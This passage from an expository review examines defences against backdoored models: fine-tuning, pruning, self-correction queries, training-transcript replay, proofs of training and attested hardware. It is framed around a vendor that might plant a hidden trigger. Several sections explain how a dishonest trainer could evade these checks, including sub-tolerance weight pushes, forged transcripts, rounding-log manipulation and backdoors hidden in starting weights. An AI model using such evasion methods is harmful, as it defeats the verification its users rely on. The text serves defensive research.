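| SVHN | ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| SVHN | ViT | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

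Fine-tuning almost completely removed the backdoor from the ResNet-18 for house numbers and the ConvNet for traffic signs. It barely affected the backdoor in the ConvNet for CIFAR-10, so the type of network doesn't determine the result.

A recipient couldn't draw up this table for its own model, because it doesn't have the trigger. It could measure accuracy, but the result would be misleading. On the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, a single pass of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, recovering most of what was lost to the attack, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

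Eggen and colleagues say that fine-tuning always succeeds if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training the model again. That is a reasonable expectation for ordinary networks, but it fails for a network that gradient descent can't change. Fine-tuning for that long also gives up most of the savings from using someone else's model.

### Pruning, clipping and noise

Eggen and colleagues also tried three cruder changes to the weights of their backdoored models. Pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data, on the theory that they contain the backdoor. Clipping limits extreme weights to a fixed value, and noise injection adds a random number to each weight. The researchers made each change as strong as they could while aiming to lose no more than about 5% of accuracy.

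Across the sixteen combinations of network, source class and target class, the trigger still worked 44% to 100% of the time after pruning, 35% to 100% after clipping and 55% to 100% after adding noise. On the ResNet18 models, pruning lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points, noise by 2 to 6 and clipping by 1 to 5. Pruning sometimes helped the attacker. On one model for tissue images, it raised the trigger's success rate from 88% to 99% while accuracy fell from 87% to 80%.

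Some of the clipping results don't support Eggen and colleagues' conclusion that none of the defences disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable. On one ResNet18 for blood cells, clipping lowered the trigger's success from 90% to 54% and accuracy by only one point. The same trigger worked 49% of the time on the model without the backdoor, so clipping undid most of what the backdoor added. But on the two ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the trigger's success by only one point. Eggen and colleagues expected their backdoor to be hard to remove because it amplifies a direction that the network needs for its ordinary task.

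### Asking about other inputs

The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* doesn't change the model's weights. It adapts a technique from the 1980s for getting correct answers out of faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gets 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random. To find 38 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 38 + 71 and 45 − 71. If the program correctly returns 9 and 74, the user then asks for 9 + 74 to get 83. Most such attempts succeed, so after many attempts with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right, even if the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

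A dishonest trainer doesn't scatter errors at random, so the recipient has to query the model where the trainer can't have prepared many wrong answers. Goldwasser and colleagues work this out for models that predict a number when the correct number is close to a linear function of the inputs. For example, the bank might want to know how much an applicant can afford to repay. Call the application *x*\*, and assume that Snoogle may have tampered with the model's answer to it. The bank proceeds as follows:

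1. It picks a random point *x* from the set of possible inputs.
2. It draws a line from *x*\* through *x* to the edge of the set and picks a second point *x*′ on that line.
3. It queries the model at *x* and *x*′ and works out what a linear function with those two values would give at *x*\*.
4. It repeats this with new random points and takes the median of the results.

If *f* is the suspect model and *r* and *r*′ are the distances of *x* and *x*′ from *x*\*, the estimate in step 3 is

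$$y^*=\frac{r'f(x)-r\,f(x')}{r'-r}.$$

With distances of 0.98 and 0.995 and answers of 13.92 and 13.98, this gives 10. The calculation doesn't use the model's own answer at *x*\*, so it doesn't matter what Snoogle has set that answer to.

The bank has to choose *x*′ so that, taken by itself, it is also spread evenly over the whole set. Picking it evenly along the line would not achieve this. Suppose the inputs have 100 entries and form a ball of radius 1 with *x*\* at the centre. Half of the points picked evenly along the line would lie within 0.5 of the centre, but that region holds only about one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of the ball's volume. Snoogle could fill it with wrong answers without a visible loss of accuracy. The bank must therefore pick the distance *r* from the centre with probability density 100*r*<sup>99</sup>, which puts nearly all of the points close to the edge.

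If the model is badly wrong on 1% of inputs, each attempt has at most a 2% chance of using a bad answer. The chance that more than half of 25 attempts use a bad answer is less than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection, because it queries the model only near *x*\*, and Snoogle can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

### What the linear method costs

The two points are usually close together and far from *x*\*, so small errors in the model's answers become larger errors in the estimate. If the second answer in the example were 13.99 instead of 13.98, the estimate would be 9.35 instead of 10. In general, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to the number of inputs, *n*. To guarantee an estimate within δ of what a clean model would predict, Goldwasser and colleagues require the suspect model to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 inputs,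 the model would have to be accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs to guarantee the bank estimates within $1,000.

Snoogle can still choose where the estimate falls within that $1,000 range. Goldwasser and colleagues have a better version for cases where the correct answers differ from a linear function only by independent random noise. Its error grows by a factor of about *n*<sup>0.9</sup>, ignoring constants, or 63 instead of 100 in the example. Its estimates are also correct on average, so Snoogle can't systematically push an applicant's result up or down.

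The basic method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on *n*, whereas fitting a linear model from scratch takes at least about *n* labelled examples. But the bank also has to check that Snoogle's model is accurate on average, and the number of examples this takes grows as one over the square of the permitted error rate. For an error rate of 1%, the bank needs on the order of 10,000 examples, which is easily enough to fit a linear model with 100 inputs itself. The linear case therefore mainly shows that a backdoor can be removed without finding it.

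### Which tasks allow it

The same idea works when the correct answers are close to a polynomial, a formula that also contains squares, products and higher powers of the inputs, but the errors grow much faster. For *n* inputs and highest power *d*, they grow by a factor of about (*nd*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>*d*</sup>, ignoring constants. With 100 inputs and a highest power of 2, that factor is 160,000.

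Goldwasser and colleagues also treat yes-or-no tasks whose inputs are random bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any rule for such inputs is a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> is +1 if the applicant has a job and *x*<sub>2</sub> is +1 if the applicant has never defaulted. A rule that answers +1 only when both are true is

$$-\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

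The method requires the correct rule to be close to one in which no product has a small non-zero weight. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few bits both qualify. Any sufficiently accurate model must then give noticeable weight to the same products, whatever else the trainer has hidden in it. The bank can find these products by querying the model with an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. It then estimates the weights from its own labelled examples. The resulting model is entirely new and is guaranteed to be practically the same whether or not Snoogle planted a backdoor.

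These guarantees hold even if the trainer is dishonest, but they require strong assumptions about the data. The linear method requires inputs spread evenly over a known convex set (one with no holes or dents), and the method for bits requires every combination of bits to be equally likely. Real loan applications satisfy neither condition, since people with high incomes tend to ask for larger loans. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some assumption about the data is necessary, and they call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

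### Mitigation compared with detection

A recipient who can recover the right answer can also spot suspicious inputs. The bank can compare the recovered answer for each application with the model's answer and examine any application where they differ. This doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, because the bank learns about the backdoor only after a customer submits a triggered application. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since the model may have made a mistake. The comparison is much less useful for tasks such as writing a letter, where two different answers can both be acceptable. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser examine how the two kinds of defence are related.

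Who chooses the data and who chooses the input also matters. In 2024, Paul Christiano and three colleagues studied a game in which, as Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses the task and the data, but the defender has to classify a randomly chosen input. The defender has the weights but no correctly labelled examples. Christiano and his colleagues proved that defence is possible for some classes of function and impossible for others. The loan example reverses this setup, because Snoogle has no control over which borrowers repay, but its customers choose what to write on their applications.

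### What the recipient must already have

To fine-tune a model, the bank needs the model's weights and a set of clean, correctly labelled examples. The examples should come from the bank's own records, because Snoogle could slip triggered examples into any data it supplied and so reinforce the backdoor. To prune the network, the bank needs clean data to find which parts are inactive. It also needs labelled examples to measure how much any of these changes reduces accuracy.

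Self-correction works through queries alone, so even an API customer could use it if the provider always ran the same model. But the customer must know how the inputs are distributed and have good reason to believe that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function. A bank might know this about a simple credit score. Few recipients would know it about photographs or text, where people use neural networks because no simple formula gives the right answers.

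## Training transcripts checked by replay

The methods so far start from the finished model. A recipient can also check some of the training that produced it. For this, the trainer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order of use, the code, the settings, the random seeds and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier, who may be the recipient or an auditor, picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, repeats the training with the listed data and settings, and compares the result with the second.

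Replaying the whole transcript takes as much computation as the original training, so most verifiers replay only a sample. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays 20 at random, it has a 2% chance of catching a single false segment. With 50 false segments, the chance is about 64.5%. The verifier would have to replay 950 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a single false one. The trainer must also commit to the whole transcript before it learns which segments the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could repair only those.

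A backdoor may need only one false segment. Suppose Snoogle trains honestly up to checkpoint 400, changes some weights by hand and then continues honestly. Every later segment replays correctly, because the verifier also starts from the altered weights. Further training might erase the backdoor, but Snoogle could use one that gradient descent doesn't change, or alter the weights in the last segment. The verifier can at least rule out a change in the last segment by always replaying it.

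### Why honest replays differ

Even an honest replay rarely reproduces the recorded weights exactly. As with formal verifiers, rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. A graphics processor, or GPU, divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and data order. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but the weights differed between types.

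Most verifiers therefore accept a replay that ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. By the definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a transcript is valid if every step satisfies

$$d\bigl(\theta_{i+1},\,g(\theta_i,x_i)\bigr)\le\epsilon.$$

Here θ<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the weights at checkpoint *i*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> for the data used next, and *g* for the training procedure. The distance between two sets of weights is *d*, and ε is the tolerance. The verifier rejects honest trainers if ε is too small and accepts dishonest ones if it is too large.

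A trainer can exploit even a small tolerance by spreading a change over many segments. Suppose each segment moves the weights by a distance of 1 and the tolerance is 0.05. A trainer who adds a push of 0.05 in the same direction in each of 100 segments can shift the weights by 5, unless ordinary training counteracts the pushes, and every segment will still pass. Hardware noise of the same size in random directions would add up to only about 0.5. A verifier who replayed several segments could notice that the differences all point the same way, but only if it recorded their directions as well as their lengths. *OVIG* (2026) warns that checks of this kind become easier to exploit as segments get longer, and compares gradients instead.

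### Forged transcripts

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed replay mainly so that developers could show they had trained a model themselves. The trainer records the intermediate weights, the data behind each update, signatures of that data and the settings. The verifier replays the largest updates first. This catches crude forgeries, but a trainer can avoid the check by keeping a tampered update small. *ReplayAudit* (2026) addresses this by grouping steps by measurements sealed during training and replaying steps drawn at random from the groups.

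The 2021 method is meant to stop people from claiming models they did not train, so it only has to resist forgers who use less computing power than the original training took. A trainer hiding a backdoor has already done the training and may be willing to use additional computing power.

Forgery proved possible even with limited resources. In the earlier example of gradient descent, where *x* was 2 and the right answer 6, one step raised the weight from 1 to 1.8. A forger who wants the weight to end at 3 can list the answer as 12 instead. The slope is then −40, and the step adds 2 to the weight.

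The attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) does something similar to whole networks. The forger makes up a series of intermediate weights, then alters data points slightly until training on them leads from each set of weights to the next. The resulting transcript passes verification with fewer training steps than the real one took. A bank that supplied its own records could notice that the listed data doesn't match its copies, but it would have nothing to compare if Snoogle chose the data.

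A forger can also choose convenient starting weights. In the extreme case, the forger lists the finished weights as the random starting point, so no training is necessary. Srivastava and colleagues point out that running the original method strictly, with the weights saved at every step, takes a lot of storage. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, needs 2.78 GB per step. The trainer must also trust the verifier with its data and all its checkpoints.

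### Checking which data the trainer used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the stricter goal that a verifier should be able to tell which data produced a model even if a dishonest trainer uses more compute on the forgery than on the training. To prevent the trainer from picking convenient starting weights or inventing data, they derive the random seed from the data itself. They then look for signs that the trainer used the listed data.

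Their main test relies on a language model doing unusually well on text it has just seen. For each data point, the verifier subtracts the model's error on that point from its average error on held-out data. In an honest transcript, this difference is typically largest at the checkpoint right after the segment containing the point, then fades as training continues. The verifier only has to run the model to measure this, so it can check every segment.

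Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In one attack, the trainer joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having been trained on the data before it. In another attack, the trainer filled the gap with averages of two checkpoints. Their error on held-out data was plausible, but they showed no sign of having been trained on the listed text.

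If the verifier samples 1% of the data points, the test takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training, plus whatever is needed to replay any suspicious segments. The verifier needs machines that can reproduce parts of the run, though they need not match the original hardware exactly. The trainer has to disclose its data, code and weights to the verifier and trust it to keep them secret.

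The test is much less useful against data the trainer adds but doesn't list, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to look for. Replaying the right segment revealed the additions that Choi and colleagues tried, which also made the weights move further than usual. But their smallest addition was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, while Lelle's adapters needed only 25 poisoned examples. A trainer could also leave out some listed data to make room for the hidden data, so that the weights move a normal distance.

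Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights. A trainer might also hide a larger change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports, which shrinks each step. Like the other methods here, theirs doesn't stop a trainer from openly listing poisoned data. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because its data is not known in advance.

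### Making different hardware agree

A verifier that could reproduce the weights exactly wouldn't need a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieve exact reproduction by having the trainer compute with extra digits, round after each layer, and record some of its rounding decisions. Most hardware differences affect only the extra digits, which rounding removes.

Rounding alone fails when a value lies near the boundary between two rounded values. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer's machine computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001. The trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3, and this difference grows as training continues. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. For values close to a whole number, the trainer instead records that the auditor should round as usual. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets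 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on all three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 rounding decisions per training step.

The auditor repeats the whole training run and stores a hash of each checkpoint in a Merkle tree. If the tree's root matches the trainer's, the checkpoints are identical. If not, the two parties work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about twenty comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method detects changes even if they are small, late or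 spread out.

Checking a transcript requires a second full training run. The method also makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed rounding log takes up 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 log totals about 7 TB over the experiment's 100 passes through the data, while the network's weights take up less than 100 MB. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

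The trainer has to give the auditor its settings, random numbers and rounding logs, as well as the weights if the base model is proprietary. At least one of the auditors the recipient hires has to be honest, and every party has to trust the auditor. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could have two competing training services audit each other.

In their scheme, the client starts an audit when it suspects something. That works for a model that has obviously learned too little, but a client whose model has an undetectable backdoor has no reason to be suspicious, so it would have to order audits routinely or at random. If it audited one model in twenty, a dishonest trainer would have a 95% chance of getting away with any particular backdoor, although a trainer with many clients would probably be caught eventually.

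Snoogle could also manipulate the rounding log. If it knows the auditor's hardware, it can work out where both machines come close to a rounding boundary and choose the direction it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it can only choose among models that the agreed data and settings could produce, and that these differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. But 25 free choices in a single step allow about 33 million combinations, and the researchers leave the effects of this manipulation to future work. Their argument also requires the auditor to reject a recorded direction when its own value is not close to a boundary.

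### Comparing several providers

A client that lacks the hardware to replay a training run can pay other providers to do it. In the method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2025, one provider does the whole run. For some parts of the run, the client sends the same starting weights, data and settings to several other providers and compares the models they return.

The client compares the models' behaviour, not their weights. It shows each model partly masked versions of some reference images, fits a simple linear model to that model's answers and measures how much the linear models differ. Honest providers should return models that behave alike, so the client finds the tightest cluster of distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main provider belongs with the honest ones.

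Jia and colleagues tested this 15 times, each time with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones that used different backdoors. The method flagged all 120 malicious servers and one of the 120 honest ones, which matches the reported accuracy of 99.6%. It also withstood attackers who knew how the comparison worked and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one.

These results apply only to stretches that the client replicates. If a backdoor takes one step to plant, the chance of catching it is at most the share of steps that the client repeats elsewhere. One of the training runs had 90,000 steps, divided into 45 stretches of 2,000. If the client sent the same five stretches to each of seven other providers, it would have an 11% chance of covering the tampered step and would pay for 70,000 extra steps, 78% of the original run. Jia and colleagues expect many backdoors to fade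 if the trainer doesn't reinforce them, which would force the trainer to tamper more often.

The client needs about six honest providers for an accuracy above 95%, and it has to give its data to all of them. It also has to assume that dishonest providers don't cooperate, because if several return the same backdoored model, those models form a tight cluster of their own. In one test, five of 15 models came from a single malicious provider, and the method still detected it because most of the models were honest. Jia and colleagues warn that the method could make many errors if dishonest providers work together and are at least as numerous as honest ones.

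They also assume that every backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour. The signature backdoor is a counterexample, because the client can't find any input on which the backdoored model answers differently. If the trainer could fit the signature check into the client's architecture, comparing answers wouldn't reveal it. Comparing weights might reveal it, but in the experiments malicious servers could defeat that comparison by lowering their learning rate. The behavioural measure works only for classifiers, so the method doesn't yet extend to models that generate text.

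### Recording every update during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the replay to the trainer's own machines. A program runs alongside the training and records every update by storing short fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after, and the optimiser's state (the running values that the training algorithm carries from step to step). A random draw then determines whether the program immediately repeats the update to check it. In the experiments, it repeated 1% of updates.

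The program signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so the trainer can't replace an entry later. The verifier checks this record against the starting and final weights without repeating any training, and the trainer doesn't have to reveal its data or method. For a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

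If the program caught every false update that it repeated, its chance of missing all *k* false updates would be 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 99% for one false update, 61% for 50 and 5% for 300. Liu and Sharma found in experiments that the method was almost certain to catch undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But they spread the data evenly over the run. If a trainer put 25 poisoned examples into a single update, the program would have only a 1% chance of checking that update.

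The formal guarantee is weaker still, because a trainer may design a change that doesn't affect the fingerprint of the weights. When the program repeats an update, it compares the fingerprints, the optimiser's state and one randomly chosen weight. If a change affected one weight in a million and left the fingerprint and the optimiser's state intact, the program would miss it 999,999 times in a million even when it repeated that update. Liu and Sharma tried to construct harmful changes of this kind in a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint exposed all the changes they report. This is encouraging, but a more skilled attacker might find a change that the fingerprint misses.

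The recipient must also trust the recording program, which runs on machines that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate its central part, the attestor, and assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. They tested this assumption by giving an AI agent the software and eight hours to forge a record. The agent failed, but they acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. Snoogle could spend months on the same task and would need to succeed only once. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographically secure attestation method, but they use obfuscation because it is faster.

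If the training method is kept secret, the update rule itself could plant a backdoor without the recipient knowing. The record would still show that the trainer followed the rule it committed to. Liu and Sharma limit the rule's size so that it can't contain a large hidden dataset, but a short instruction to change certain weights might still fit. A recipient who worries about backdoors should insist on reading the rule.

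Finally, Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't hide much in the starting weights because the verifier can inspect them. The Fourier backdoor shows that this assumption can fail. Its key determines the random weights before training begins, and no efficient inspection is known to reveal the backdoor. The trainer could then carry out every update honestly and produce a flawless record.

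## Cryptographic proofs of training and attested hardware

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof of a claim about how a committed model was trained. Unlike a replay of sampled segments, it can cover every training step, and the recipient can check it in seconds or minutes without seeing the data or weights. But the trainer has to do far more computation. How useful the proof is to the recipient depends on which claim the trainer proves.

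### Three claims

A trainer might prove any of the following:

1. It computed every update correctly, from committed starting weights and committed data.
2. The finished model reaches a stated loss (average error) on a particular set of examples.
3. The finished model is nearly as good as any model in a given class.

The first claim rules out weights that Snoogle changed by hand, even in a single step, but not a backdoor that came in with the inputs to the computation. Snoogle could commit to poisoned data, or to random weights that already contain the Fourier backdoor, and then compute every update correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, which is a separate problem.

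A backdoored model can satisfy the second and third claims even if Snoogle cheated throughout, because both concern average performance. A model with the signature backdoor gives the same answers as the original on every input that anyone without the key can find, so its measured loss is the same. A model would probably fail to satisfy these claims only if its backdoor noticeably reduced accuracy, like the one in the ResNet-18 networks for house numbers.

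### How a trainer proves one step

The trainer first commits to the data and the weights. It then rewrites the training step as a long list of equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. The equations cover the forward pass (computing the model's answer), the backward pass (computing how the error changes with each weight) and the change to the weights. The trainer must show that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitments.

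Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying lists of numbers and adding up the products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without repeating it. Suppose the inputs are 2, 3, 1, 4 and the weights are 5, 1, 2, 3, and the trainer claims that the sum of the products is 27. The method works as follows:

- The trainer splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second. The inputs become 2 − *x* and 3 + *x*, and the weights become 5 − 3*x* and 1 + 2*x*. Setting *x* to 0 gives the first halves, and setting it to 1 gives the second halves.
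- The trainer sends the sum of the products as a formula, (2 − *x*)(5 − 3*x*) + (3 + *x*)(1 + 2*x*) = 13 − 4*x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup>. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 13 and 14, add up to 27.
- The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4, where the formula gives 77. The trainer now has to show that the lists (−2, 7) and (−7, 9) have a sum of products of 77, which is a claim about lists half as long.

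They repeat this until one number is left from each list, and the verifier checks those two numbers against the commitments. A sum of a million products takes about twenty rounds. If the true sum is 27 and the trainer claims 28, it has to send a formula that differs from the correct one in the first round. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of *x*, and the verifier chooses from about 2<sup>254</sup>. The trainer would therefore almost certainly have to defend another false claim in each later round, until the final check exposes it.

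Some operations in a network, such as exponentials, are inefficient to write as equations. For these, the trainer and verifier agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table. The basic sumcheck method reveals information about the numbers, so a zero-knowledge version hides the trainer's messages inside further commitments.

A training run has many steps, and each must start with the weights the previous one produced. The verifier could check each step's proof separately and compare the commitments. Alternatively, the trainer can combine the proofs, so that each later step's proof also shows that the trainer had a valid proof for the previous step. The verifier then only needs to check the last proof.

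### What the proofs cost

Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and turns it into a probability. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves that gradient descent steps for deep networks were computed correctly and combines the proofs. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier.

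*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends proofs of training to language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The trainer keeps these weights fixed and trains only a LoRA adapter, but the proof must still cover the computation through the whole model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs of training for decision trees. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the second claim, that the model has a stated loss, for language models.

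| System | Model | What one proof covers | Committing | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Training run | 62 min | 10 min | 30 s | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | One step | 3.6 min | 14.7 min | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion weights | One adapter step on one example | 2.6–9.2 min | 2.0–4.2 min | 1.9–3.7 s | 136–233 MB (commitments) |
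| Melissaris and colleagues | 100 decision trees | Training run | Not listed separately | 22 min | During the exchange | 61 GB exchanged |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | Loss on 512 tokens | 2.3–3.4 min | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s | 17–20 MiB |

The figures for the first two systems come from Liang and colleagues, who give conflicting accounts of whether they ran the 2023 system themselves or copied its published figures. The measurements also come from different machines, so the table shows rough scale but can't be used to rank the systems.

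At Kaizen's rate, proving a run of 90,000 steps, like one in Jia and colleagues' replication experiments, would take about two and a half years. Lelle's poisoned adapters needed only 571 training examples. With the language models that Liao and colleagues tested, proving one pass through that many examples would take 19 to 40 hours, not counting the commitments. If the trainer had committed to the 25 poisoned examples along with the rest, the proof would be valid and the adapter would still have its backdoor.

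Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the language-model system again under its later name, VeriLoRA. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 38 seconds with a 64-token text and 253 seconds with a 2,048-token text, respectively 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Checking took 12 to 40 seconds, much longer than the original paper reported. The two papers share a corresponding author, so this isn't an independent test, but the later figures are less favourable to the system.

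Memory is a constraint as well as time. A step for a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics processor has, and took 327 seconds on an 80 GB one. Xia and colleagues also reviewed twenty hardware designs for speeding up such proofs and found that only three had been evaluated on neural networks, all of them convolutional. Speeding up one operation often makes another the bottleneck. One design made sumcheck about eight times as fast but the whole proof at most 1.64 times as fast.

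### A proof for a loan model

The work on decision trees is closest to the bank's case. XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, trains a series of small trees, each of which corrects errors in the earlier ones. Melissaris and colleagues' method checks that each split in the finished trees was the best one available and that the numbers at the ends of the branches are right. The trainer doesn't have to prove that it repeated the search for splits. The method can check the trees in parallel, although training has to build them one after another.

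They tested it on data about credit-card customers, some of whom had defaulted. Proving the training of 100 trees took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower one. The customer has to take part while the trainer produces the proof, so the trainer can't publish it for everyone.

This version of XGBoost uses no random numbers and avoids rounding differences between machines, so a given dataset and settings can produce only one correct model. If the bank supplied the data and settings, Snoogle couldn't plant a backdoor and still produce a valid proof. But a bank with the data could train such a small model itself in seconds. The proof is more useful when a vendor wants to keep its data and model secret, but in that case the bank can't tell whether the data was poisoned.

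The proof method must also be sound. Melissaris and colleagues found that earlier systems let a cheating trainer exploit the way numbers wrap around in modular arithmetic. For example, 0 and 31 are the same number modulo 31, but in binary they are 00000 and 11111. If the first digit stands for the sign, the trainer can choose which sign to report and could use this to pass off a poor split as the best one. The researchers added checks that prevent this, and they warn that the same weakness can affect proofs for other kinds of model.

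### Proving a stated loss

Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The auditor first chooses the measure and the range of acceptable results. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't tailor the model to them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves the result. This requires the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand steps or a billion.

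The times in the table are estimates for this procedure. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers of the right size and added the results. For a model with 13 billion weights, the total was 131 seconds. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to a fixed precision, so a recipient who wants the certified model has to use that copy.

The auditor learns roughly what it would learn by running the model on the same texts, and is also assured that the answers came from the committed weights. That would help an API customer who suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper model. It doesn't help against a backdoor whose trigger the auditor can't find, such as the one Draguns and colleagues built into transformer weights. Liang and colleagues say their certificate should not be read as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

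The proof also fixes the architecture, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses all of it. Xia and colleagues note that a provider can choose weights that make a large model compute no more than a much smaller one would, and the proof will still be valid.

### Checking that no better model exists

A bank can measure a model's error on its own records, but that doesn't show whether another model would do much better. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked whether an untrusted trainer could prove that no other model would do much better to someone with too little data to find a good model alone. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits them with starting the study of this problem, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification.

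Let *L*(*h*) be the share of the whole population that model *h* classifies wrongly, and let *H* be the class of models under consideration. The verifier should accept an honest trainer's model and, with high probability, reject any model that fails the condition

$$L(h)\le\min_{h'\in H}L(h')+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small tolerance. The minimum is the hard part, because it covers every model in the class.

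For example, suppose the class consists of all rules that approve applicants above some income. Snoogle points out that 6% of applicants earn less than $30,000 but would repay, and another 6% earn more but would default. Any cut-off of $30,000 or more refuses the first group, and any lower cut-off approves the second, so every rule in the class is wrong about at least 6% of applicants. The bank can confirm the two percentages on a sample of its own records. If Snoogle's rule is wrong about 7%, the bank knows that no other cut-off would improve on it by more than one percentage point.

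With a single cut-off, the bank could easily find the best rule itself. The 2021 paper extends the idea to a class of rules with *d* separate cut-offs, where the number of examples needed for checking grows roughly with √*d* instead of *d*. The guarantee for this class is weaker, because the accepted model may have up to twice the smallest possible error. The paper also describes a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. Saachi Mutreja and Shafer later proved that the number of examples a verifier needs grows at least as fast as √*d* for any class, where *d* is now a general measure of how rich the class is. At *d* = 10,000, a verifier could therefore need about a hundredth of the data needed for learning, ignoring constants.

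The trainer can also have a better source of data than the verifier. In another 2021 protocol, the trainer can ask for the correct label of any input it chooses, while the verifier sees only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* develops more protocols of this type for certain yes-or-no functions with a known mathematical structure that the verifier can use. For an ordinary deep network, nobody knows how to compute the lowest error that any choice of weights could achieve.

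Even a perfect protocol of this kind would accept a backdoored model, because triggered inputs are too rare to raise the model's error by anything close to ε.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Attested hardware can support the first claim with much less computation than a cryptographic proof. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine owner's other software. The chip hashes the program when it starts, then signs an attestation, a statement that contains this hash and other values such as hashes of the training data and the finished weights. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the chip's signing key. The recipient checks the signature and the certificate, compares the program's hash with that of the code it approved, and checks that the weights it received match their signed hash.

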